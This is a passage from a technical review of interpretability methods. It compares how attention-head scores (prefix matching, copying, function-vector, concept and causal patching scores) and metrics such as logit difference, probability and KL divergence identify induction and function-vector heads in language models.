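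Chen, Ying and colleagues measured both properties for every head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For copying, they used direct logit attribution to measure each head's contribution to the correct next token at each position in the second copy, and compared this with its contributions to 512 random tokens not in the sequence. If a head adds 0.6 to the correct token's logit, and its contributions to the random tokens average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its copying score is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5. Heads with large outputs get no advantage, because their contributions to the random tokens are larger too.

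They called a head an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both the prefix-matching and copying scores. Seven of the 1,024 heads did. About 51 heads pass each test, so if the scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both on average (51 × 51/1,024), and seven or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the scores are related. But about 44 of the 51 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores failed the copying test. Cohen's kappa for the two selections is about 0.09, which is very weak agreement for two parts of one definition.

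The low agreement may partly reflect the cut-off. If the model has only about ten induction heads, a list of 51 heads must include many that aren't induction heads, and the two scores might agree better on the highest-ranked heads.

On the other hand, the way Chen, Ying and colleagues measure copying should increase the overlap. Their score measures whether a head promotes the correct next token, whereas Olsson and colleagues measure whether it promotes the token it attends to. A head that reliably copies whatever it attends to will therefore fail Chen, Ying and colleagues' test if it attends to the wrong place. Conversely, a head in a late layer may promote the correct token without attending to the target, because earlier induction heads have written that token into the residual stream.

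The copying score was useful for the paper's own question. The ten heads that most strongly carried the user's opinion had copying scores around zero, and none passed both tests. This agreed with a separate experiment, in which largely the same heads carried the opinion when the user described an answer without using any of its words.

Chen, Luo and Pan provide a different kind of evidence that attention is only part of the mechanism. They estimate how much each training sample strengthens a chosen head, then retrain the model with the highest-ranked samples duplicated to see whether the head forms sooner. For this estimate, they usually measure what the head does by its direct contribution to the logit of the correct continuation. When they used prefix-matching attention instead, the samples they selected had a weaker effect. They attribute this to the value and output matrices, which the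 attention measure ignores. They show the difference only in a plot and don't give its size, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for how much the score leaves out.

### Attention and causal effect

A head that attends to the right token and promotes it may still have little effect on the model's answer, since other heads may do the same. Feucht and colleagues therefore compared attention with a causal measure. Their clean prompt contained a random sequence twice. In the corrupted prompt, they replaced the first copy with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy from. They then patched each head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and recorded how much the probability of the correct next token rose.

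In Llama-2-7b, this causal copying score had a correlation of 0.63 with the head's attention to the next token. If the relationship is linear, attention accounts for about 40% of the variance in causal effect. As with other correlations across heads, a few very strong heads may account for much of this one. The attention measure was value-weighted and taken at one position per prompt, so the ordinary prefix-matching score might correlate more or less strongly with the causal score.

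The same study found heads that copy from context in a way the prefix-matching score isn't designed to detect. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", which its tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane", an ordinary induction head attends to "window". The heads that Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads attend to "ane", the last token, and help copy the whole word. These heads' causal scores correlated 0.44 with attention to the last token of a word.

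Few heads ranked among the strongest of both kinds. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Disabling the concept-copying heads damaged translation and left verbatim copying intact. The prefix-matching score is computed on random tokens, which contain no words for a concept-copying head to work on, so a low score is poor evidence that a head does no copying.

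*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared attention patterns with ablation effects during training in three models with about a billion active parameters. It studied first-token and previous-token heads, not induction heads. Xu selected heads with a clear attention pattern at the end of training, then measured at each earlier checkpoint how strongly they attended to their usual target relative to random positions. A ratio of 30 counted as a clear pattern. Xu then zeroed the heads' outputs and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same number of heads.

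The pattern and the damage did not appear together:

| Model and training so far | Heads | Attention ratio | Effect of ablation, compared with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, 2 billion tokens | first-token | 0.6 | accuracy 6.1 standard deviations lower |
| Pythia 1B, 1 billion tokens | previous-token | 74 | loss 5.4 standard deviations *lower*, so predictions improved |
| OLMoE, 419 billion tokens | first-token | 30 | accuracy 6.1 standard deviations lower |
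| OLMoE, 838 billion tokens | first-token | 187 | accuracy 5.8 standard deviations lower |

In OLMo, removing the heads did harm before they had developed their attention pattern, whereas in Pythia the pattern was already strong before removing them did any harm. In OLMoE, the pattern became six times sharper while the effect of ablation hardly changed. Xu concludes that attention pattern and function are distinct constructs. If attention were just a less sensitive measure of function, the pattern should never appear before the function, as it did in Pythia.

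Five random control sets are too few to make the exact numbers reliable. The true standard deviation could plausibly be almost three times the estimate, which would reduce 6.1 to about 2. The OLMo result also depends on the metric, since OLMo's loss was only 0.4 standard deviations from the controls. Xu warns that zeroing can have more extreme effects than gentler interventions.

The word "function" is also a problem. The ablation shows that OLMo's future first-token heads were useful after 2 billion tokens, but they might have been doing something different from what they did later. Similarly, Pythia's previous-token heads may have been working correctly before anything used their output, since the induction heads that rely on them sit in later layers and may form later. Xu says the study cannot explain the Pythia case. The results do show that a head can have a clear attention pattern without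 mattering to the model's output at that point in training. It is unclear how often this happens with induction heads.

### Evidence for the score

The prefix-matching score has an advantage over most attention scores because researchers understand the mechanism behind the attention pattern it measures. An earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. In the invented example, the position of the first "seven" carries a record that "lamp" came before it. At the second "lamp", the induction head's query matches that record, so the head attends to "seven".

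This mechanism needs at least two layers, and induction heads appear in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads formed early in models of every size with more than one layer. They also changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them. Whether the heads drive few-shot learning in large models is a separate question.

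Chen, Luo and Pan found that a head's attention and its effect on the output can develop together. In Pythia-14M, they tracked one induction head's prefix-matching score through training, along with how far the correct token's logit fell when they set that head's output to zero. The two measures rose over the same period and responded in the same way when the researchers added or removed influential training data. They conclude that the score is a robust proxy. But they chose this head because it was the model's strongest induction head, so the result gives little evidence about how many other heads would score well without affecting the output.

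Ablating larger groups of heads gives mixed support. Bajaj and colleagues showed models several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a repetition, and asked them to repeat the last list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability of moving correctly from one letter to the next was 0.98. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced it to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads from outside the top 300 reduced it only to 0.90. The ranking evidently contains useful information, whatever explains the high average scores. In the base version of the model, however, the probability was 0.54 after disabling 25 high-scoring heads and 0.46 after disabling 25 random heads.

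Some of the best evidence comes from a method that needs no text at all. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, studied models that use rotary position encoding. These models rotate each query and key vector by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between two tokens depends partly on their content and partly on the distance between them. Bento compares the two parts with a quantity called ρ:

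ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²

Here G(0) is the product of the query and key matrices without any rotation, and P(Δ) is the change to that product when the tokens are Δ positions apart. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Bento averages over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can handle. A head with a low ρ matches tokens similarly at any distance. An induction head should have a low ρ, because it has to find a repeated token wherever it occurred.

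This prediction held in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, where the Spearman correlation between ρ and the induction score ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. Since ρ depends only on the weights, the agreement cannot come from a peculiarity of the random-token prompts. A rank correlation this strong also shows that the relationship extends beyond a few top heads.

The relationship is still fairly loose. The ten strongest induction heads in Mistral-7B were in the lowest 30% of ρ values, a group of about 300 heads. Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. Part of the correlation may come from heads that attend by position, such as previous-token heads, which should have a high ρ and a low induction score. Because ρ uses only the query and key matrices, it supports the score as a measure of attention but provides no evidence about copying.

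### The Mechanistic Validity verdict

The Mechanistic Validity website's *Case Study* on induction heads is more favourable. It rates them "Triangulated" and calls them the strongest mechanistic claim in interpretability. It lists six predictions and marks them all as confirmed, including that the heads copy tokens, depend on a previous-token head, appear suddenly during training and occur across model families. This is a reasonable use of Cronbach and Meehl's approach, since the predictions are quite different and the mechanism explains why they should all hold.

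The case for the measurements is much weaker. The page includes a multitrait-multimethod matrix whose two methods are the attention pattern and a copying score computed from the weights. But its cells contain "High", "Low" and "?" where Campbell and Fiske would put correlations, and it gives no reliabilities. Without numbers, a reader can't check whether agreement between the methods exceeds what a shared method would produce.

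The matrix also lacks a second trait, because "non-induction" is only the absence of "induction". A score that is high for induction heads is low for the others by definition, so a "Low" in those cells is not evidence of discriminant validity.

The page says that copying scores have two separate peaks and that a natural threshold separates induction heads from the rest, but it doesn't show the distribution. Crosbie and Shutova said they relied on prefix matching alone because other heads copy well too, which is hard to reconcile with the page's claim. A natural threshold would also leave little need for cut-offs at 1%, 3% or 5%. The nearest available figure for the cell marked "High" is the overlap of seven heads that Chen, Ying and colleagues found. Their copying score comes from the model's activations. A score computed from the weights might agree better with attention, but the page reports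 no correlation for that either.

The page calls the copying score perfectly reliable only because the calculation is deterministic. A useful matrix would include a different role, such as attending to the previous token, and a causal method alongside the attention score. Each cell would hold a correlation across heads, like the 0.63 that Feucht and colleagues found between attention and causal copying.

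## Telling induction heads from function-vector heads

Researchers can compare induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task a prompt demonstrates. The two are easy to confuse because function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high prefix-matching scores. Confusing them could undermine the best-known claim about induction heads, that they drive in-context learning.

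### The evidence for induction heads

Most papers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from solved examples in its prompt. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a capable model answers "dirty".

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, looked for induction heads among the 4,608 heads of OPT-66B. They estimated each head's importance for 14 tasks from how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output. They then deleted heads, starting with the least important, and added up the remaining heads' prefix-matching scores. The total fell steeply only after they had deleted 40% of the heads, so the least important heads had low prefix-matching scores. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, which is why Crosbie and Shutova later relied on prefix matching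 alone.

This is a correlation between two scores, since Bansal and colleagues never removed heads in order of prefix matching. Another of their results fits the claim less well, because average accuracy barely changed until they had deleted about 70% of the heads, and by then the model had probably lost much of its prefix matching. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used slightly different rankings.

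Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing experiment. They replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads by prefix-matching score with average outputs, and compared the damage with that from random heads in the same layers. In some of their tasks, the model had to label sequences "Foo" or "Bar" according to a hidden pattern, such as whether four letters repeat a pair ("X H X H"). These are the accuracies with ten examples in the prompt:

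| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated pair | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letter | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, word categories | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated pair | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

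Guessing gives 50%, so removing about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads eliminated more than half of its advantage over guessing on both letter tasks. On ordinary language tasks, removing the high-scoring heads nearly always hurt performance more when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. This suggests that these heads help the model learn from examples, beyond any general role in processing language.

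Crosbie and Shutova say that such an experiment cannot rule out other mechanisms working alongside induction. It also cannot show that the heads they removed mattered because of induction, since a head with a high prefix-matching score may do something else in a few-shot prompt.

### The function-vector score

Todd and colleagues introduced the main rival in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). Their score is a form of activation patching. The researcher averages a head's output over many intact prompts for one task, then shuffles the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. The score is the rise in the probability of the right answer when the researcher pastes the average output into the shuffled prompt:

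S = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output, ā is its average over intact prompts, and f(·)[y] is the probability of the right answer y. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.04 to 0.10, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Because the score is a difference in probabilities, it can be close to zero even when the head has a real effect on an answer that remains very unlikely.

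The averaging limits what the score can detect. An induction head copies a particular word, which changes from prompt to prompt, so its average output contains little of any one answer. The average keeps whatever a head writes on every prompt for the task, such as a signal that the answer should be an antonym. Adding up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a function vector for the task.

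Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested function vectors by adding them to the residual stream on shuffled prompts. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. The result is good evidence that the high-scoring heads together carry usable information about the task.

Function-vector scores may rank heads well within a model without being comparable between models. Llama 2 had very low scores, and scores showed no clear trend with model size, even though removing the top heads did relatively more harm in larger models.

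### Different top heads, related scores

Yin and Steinhardt compared heads' prefix-matching and function-vector scores in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they listed the top 2% of heads by each score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. Yet in most models, the heads on each list were around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score, whereas they would average about the 50th if the scores were unrelated.

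The lack of overlap is weak evidence by itself. Four of the models have so few heads that each list contains only one to three heads, and two lists that short could easily differ by chance. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has about 20, so an overlap of 5% to 15% means one to three shared heads, compared with about 0.4 expected by chance.

The percentiles suggest that the prefix-matching score separates induction heads from function-vector heads only at the very top of the ranking, with the two mixed together further down. In a model with 1,024 heads, the 90th to 95th percentile corresponds roughly to ranks 50 to 100, so a researcher who removes the top 10% of heads by prefix matching will also remove many function-vector heads.

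Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this with a procedure they call ablation with exclusion:

1. Score every head on both prefix matching and function vectors.
2. Set aside the top 2% by function-vector score, so that these heads stay intact.
3. Go down the prefix-matching ranking and replace the outputs of the remaining heads with their averages, until the chosen share of heads (1% to 20%) is disabled.
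4. Measure few-shot accuracy and compare it with the accuracy after disabling the same number of random heads.
5. Repeat with the roles swapped, disabling heads by function-vector score while keeping the top 2% by prefix matching.

Without exclusion, disabling induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads, as in earlier work. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still lowered it severely. The difference between the two types grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model, disabling either type had a similar effect.

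So in the larger models, most of the damage that researchers would have attributed to induction came from a few heads that also had high function-vector scores. This explanation is less certain for Crosbie and Shutova's results. Their ten heads in Llama-3-8B may have included only one or two function-vector heads, since most of those should fall outside the top 1% by prefix matching. They also used a different model and tasks that depend more on matching patterns. Repeating their experiment with function-vector heads excluded from the ablation would settle the question.

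### What exclusion assumes

Excluding heads that do both jobs from the ablation controls for a confounder, but the result is hard to interpret. If disabling induction heads becomes harmless when these shared heads stay intact, then the shared heads matter, either because they carry task information or because they perform induction. A high function-vector score shows that a head's average output helps restore the answer, but not how the head produces that output.

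The swapped test helps, because function-vector heads outside the top 2% for prefix matching still matter. But those heads may still perform some induction, since even a head at the 93rd percentile for prefix matching passes the exclusion test. That head's absolute score may be small, because most heads score close to zero, so its percentile alone can't establish how strongly it matches prefixes.

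In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores early on, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head showed the reverse pattern. Training may have replaced induction in these heads with a better mechanism, or it may have added a second mechanism that diluted their attention pattern. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because removing function-vector heads without significant induction scores still hurts the model. This argument is weakened because the 2% cut-off for significance does not guarantee that those heads had stopped performing induction.

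Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction contributes to this early improvement. Their ablations tested only the finished models, so they don't rule out that induction heads mattered earlier in training.

Disabling a group of heads can also have a small effect because large individual effects cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this in Pythia-410M on a task that required inferring a numerical rule. Removing eight heads that supported the right label lowered its log-probability advantage over the wrong one by 0.25. Removing six heads that opposed it raised the advantage by 0.29, and removing all 14 left it unchanged. Wang did not select these heads with the standard function-vector score, and the intact model was right only 54.6% of the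 time on a two-way choice, so the result shows that cancellation is a risk but not how common it is. Yin and Steinhardt's induction heads could include similarly opposed groups.

The function-vector score may also have an advantage because researchers compute it on few-shot prompts and then use it to predict few-shot accuracy, while the prefix-matching score comes from random tokens. Campbell and Fiske would expect measures that share a method to agree better, whatever the heads do. Yin and Steinhardt partly guarded against this by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others. But 11 of the test tasks came from the same collection as the scoring tasks, and four more were variations on tasks in that collection. All the prompts also had the same format of ten examples and a query, so the scoring and testing still shared a method.

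This objection is limited in two ways. First, the result was not guaranteed, because the function-vector score measures whether a head's average output can restore an answer in a damaged prompt, whereas the ablation measures whether the model needs the head in an intact one. Second, the exclusion spares only heads whose average output is useful. A head that contributed by copying a different answer each time would have a low function-vector score and would still be among the heads Yin and Steinhardt disabled. If such heads were essential to their tasks, disabling them should have done more harm than disabling random heads.

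Other few-shot tasks do depend on copying. The letter-recall task that Bajaj and colleagues disrupted by removing induction heads also used ten-example prompts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for synthetic token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token at chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did somewhat better. Neither experiment kept function-vector heads intact, but together they suggest that the operation a task requires matters more than whether its prompt contains examples. Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion probably holds for tasks like finding antonyms, but not for all few-shot learning.

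### Two meanings of in-context learning

The disagreement was also partly about what the heads were supposed to explain. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference, to keep it apart from few-shot accuracy:

token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

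In tests on 10,000 texts, again with exclusion, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more. Researchers who used only one of these measures could have reached opposite conclusions about which type of head drives "in-context learning", depending on the measure they chose.

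This is reasonable evidence of discriminant validity, because a generic measure of head importance would have picked out the heads that matter most for both outcomes. However, the similarity between the text used to compute each score and the text used to measure the matching outcome could explain part of the pattern. Long texts repeat names and phrases, much as the random-token test repeats its sequence, and few-shot accuracy is measured on the same kind of prompt as the function-vector score.

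The same pattern appears in newer models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

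Kapl and colleagues also measured the damage at each position in the text, which exposes a problem with the token-loss difference. Suppose a model's loss is 3.2 at token 50 and 2.8 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that raises both losses by 0.3 leaves the difference unchanged, while one that raises only the later loss, by 0.1, reduces it to 0.3. The second ablation looks worse by this measure although it does less harm at both positions.

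Something like this happened in the ordinary transformer. When Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of its heads, the harm from losing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing. The subtraction cancels much of the first effect and keeps the second. Function-vector heads still mattered more in absolute terms, even for later tokens, although induction heads eventually overtook them in the grown and looped models. The token-loss difference therefore shows which heads' contributions grow more as the text gets longer, and these may not be the heads that help most with later tokens.

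Few-shot accuracy may also need to be split into two abilities. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes recognising which labels are possible from learning which label goes with which input. A model that only recognises that every answer is "positive" or "negative" has done the first but not the second. The paper scores heads for each ability separately, using different projections of each head's output onto the label tokens. If different heads support each ability, the effect of an ablation on accuracy will depend on whether recognising the labels or learning the mapping is harder for the model.

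### Representation and causal effect

The distinction between induction and function vectors may partly come from testing induction on literal tokens. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B examples of three-token sequences that followed the pattern ABA or ABB, with new random tokens in each example. To continue a sequence, the model must predict which role comes next, A or B, and then retrieve the token that fills it.

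Yang and colleagues patched activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles. Patching some heads in the middle layers changed the predicted role, and they call these symbolic induction heads. Across the model's heads, the patching score correlated only weakly with the prefix-matching score (0.13) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.82). They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads.

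The high correlation doesn't establish this by itself, since both scores come from patching heads in prompts with examples. But if the conclusion is right, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction over tokens with a more abstract form of induction. Their ablations would then be evidence against using the prefix-matching score to find the heads behind few-shot learning, but would leave open whether those heads perform some kind of induction.

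In one experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left high-scoring heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens, including the labels of earlier examples. In Llama-3-8B, this usually hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, which they took as evidence for induction. But Yang and colleagues note that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads both attend mainly to the last item of each example. Blocking attention to the labels could therefore disable these heads too, so the drop in performance may not be specific to induction heads.

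The word "function" might suggest that these heads represent a task in the abstract. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple choice. For each head, they calculated how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head got a high concept score if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. They then compared the heads with the highest concept scores with those that had the largest patching effects:

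| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, well above the roughly ten expected by chance. As with prefix matching, the scores are related even though their top-ranked heads mostly differ.

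Function vectors for the same relation pointed in almost unrelated directions when they came from prompts in different formats. Opiełka and colleagues added antonym vectors to a prompt that asked about "salty". A function vector taken from English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one taken from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Concept vectors from the same two formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 and 35 points, respectively. The function-vector score thus finds heads that help produce an answer in a particular format, so a high score is poor evidence that a head represents the relation independently of format. However, concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation.

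*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026) adds a comparison with people. Participants completed sequences of icons, such as AAABAAA followed by B, while the researchers recorded their brain activity and gaze. Language models did the same task with words or symbols. A head's brain score was high if the patterns that produced similar outputs in the head also produced similar brain signals in people. Across 17 models, this score's rank correlation averaged 0.02 with the patching score and 0.10 with a concept score.

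The researchers then removed heads in the order of each ranking. This table gives the largest average loss of accuracy beyond that from removing random heads:

| Ranking | Largest extra loss | Heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching effect (function-vector heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Attention to repeated items | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
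| Attention to the odd item out | at most 0.3 points | any share tested |

The patching score again had an advantage because it came from the same task as the test, although Pinier and colleagues scored heads on open-ended questions and ablated them on multiple-choice ones. The brain score rests on only 28 comparisons between eight patterns, so it may also be too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. The concept heads did matter here, so representation and causal effect can overlap more than the nearly empty top-20 lists suggest.

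The heads that attended to the odd item out give the clearest reason for caution about judging a head's importance by its attention pattern. In every model, their attention shifted between patterns much as human gaze does, yet removing them usually did less damage than removing random heads. The random heads did not come from the same layers, so differences between layers may explain some of that gap.

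## Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

A patched run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers have to reduce these to one number per head. The function-vector score uses the probability of the right answer, while Wang and colleagues used the logit difference to find the name movers. Two researchers can therefore run the same patch on the same head and report different scores.

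### The formulas

Zhang and Nanda compare three metrics for measuring the effect of a patch that copies a head's clean output into a corrupted run. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of the right answer, r, minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

| Metric | Patching effect | What counts as importance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r) | making the right answer more probable, by any route |
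| Logit difference | (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) | favouring the right answer over the chosen wrong one |
| KL divergence | D(P_clean‖P_corrupted) − D(P_clean‖P_patched) | bringing the whole output closer to the clean output |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

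It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the patching effect, the terms that involve only the clean run cancel, which leaves

KL effect = Σ P_clean(t) · [log P_patched(t) − log P_corrupted(t)]

The KL score is an average change in log-probability, weighted by each token's clean probability. On Zhang and Nanda's IOI prompts, the right name has a clean probability of about 0.48, so its log-probability gets about half the weight and other plausible tokens get the rest.

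### When the denominator is small

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the normalised logit difference as standard practice. If a researcher averages over all prompts first and divides once, every head has the same denominator, so normalising cannot change their ranking. Dividing separately for each prompt is riskier because a prompt with a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs can inflate the average. Suppose the gap is 8 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and patching a head adds 2 logits on the first and 0.3 on the second. The ratios are 0.25 and 3, which average 1.63, so the head seems to restore more than was lost. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 2.3/8.1, or 0.28.

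*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how models do arithmetic and check it, scores a circuit by computing a ratio for each prompt and averaging the ratios. It accepts the circuit if the average is between 99% and 101%. This range limits only the average, so a circuit that recovers 50% on one prompt and 150% on another would pass.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) scored circuits on individual prompts by how far the recovered fraction was from 1, so zero was a perfect score. In GPT-2 small, on sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, most circuits scored well, but one sentence's circuit scored about 20. For the same sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.27, and adding more connections raised the score to as much as 80.

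The worst scores came from sentences where the full model's clean and corrupted outputs hardly differed. When Wu and colleagues did not divide by this difference, the gap between circuit and model tended to be largest where the difference was large. They conclude that the extreme values come from the normalisation and do not show that the circuits failed. They studied circuits, but a head's normalised score has the same kind of denominator.

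One remedy is to limit the range. *Query Circuits* (2025) uses a bounded score for circuits:

1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1)

This penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and no single prompt can dominate the average. Others clip the recovered fraction to between 0 and 1. Clipping at 0 would be a mistake for individual heads because it erases every negative head. It also makes noise look like importance. If a head's recovery is +0.2 on half the prompts and −0.2 on the other half, its true average is zero, but its average after clipping is 0.1.

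Papers also normalize the logit difference in different ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define the "logit difference recovered" as the altered model's logit difference divided by the full model's, without subtracting the corrupted value. With a clean value of 4, a corrupted value of −4 and a patched value of −2, the formula in the table gives 0.25, while theirs gives −0.5. The two formulas agree only if the corrupted logit difference is zero or the patch fully restores the clean logit difference.

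Probability ratios can have the same problem. For an arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda recomputed an earlier team's metric, which divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability on the corrupted prompt. They found an extremely sharp peak at certain MLP layers and traced it to the very small denominator. On this metric, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a 99-fold gain, although the model still almost never gives the right answer.

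### The same two logits

Even without any division, a probability score depends on where the model starts. Suppose only two answers are possible and a head adds 2 to the logit of the right one. The odds are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, whatever they were before:

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability | Gain in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
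| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6 points | 1.99 | 2 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 points | 0.57 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 0.01 | 2 |

The head does the same thing in every row, but its probability score in the middle row is about 60 times its score in the top row. The starting probability depends on the other components. In a corrupted run, they usually push the model towards the wrong answer, so the correct answer starts with a low probability and patching a single head appears to do little. If a researcher had already restored a few other heads, the same patch might appear decisive.

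Log-probability avoids saturation when a token's probability is low, because it then rises almost as fast as the token's logit. It still saturates when the probability is close to 1, because log-probability cannot rise above 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer because the logit difference is roughly the sum of the components' contributions. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 contributes 1 to the logit difference, regardless of what the other heads do. This holds best for a head's direct effect. When a head acts through later heads, its effect on the logit difference can also depend on what those heads do.

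### What changed in Zhang and Nanda's experiments

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these differences matter. They used 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored each of the 144 heads in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

Logit difference and KL divergence detected the same seven heads, and probability detected six of them. The number seven means little, because six or seven of 144 heads would fall beyond two standard deviations if the scores were normally distributed. But all seven belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, so they are not a random selection.

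The head that probability missed was 11.10, one of the two negative name movers. In the corrupted run, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03. A probability cannot fall below zero, so

lowest possible score = 0 − 0.03 = −0.03

The average score over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the cut-off for a negative head at 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which is 73% of the largest drop any head could have caused but does not reach the cut-off.

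Measured in logits, the test requires an effect about three times as large from harmful heads as from helpful ones. If every prompt started at exactly 0.03, a harmful head would have to lower the probability to 0.003, a drop of about 2.3 logits against all other tokens. A helpful head would have to raise it to only 0.063, an increase of about 0.8 logits.

Zhang and Nanda confirmed the explanation by replacing all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones. The original answer then had a probability of only 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both negative heads, which logit difference still detected.

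The floor comes from measuring probability while patching into a corrupted run. If a researcher instead patches a negative head's corrupted output into the clean run, the probability starts at 0.48 and could rise by as much as 0.52, which leaves plenty of room to detect the head.

The metrics disagreed more in some of the other experiments. In one, Zhang and Nanda replaced only the two names in the first clause. In another, GPT-2 small had to complete a date range such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. In the last, they used a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, and counted each head separately at each token position.

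| Experiment | Logit difference | KL divergence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" changed | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | the same seven | the same, without 11.10 |
| IOI, first two names changed | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative: 10.7, 11.10 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.9 |
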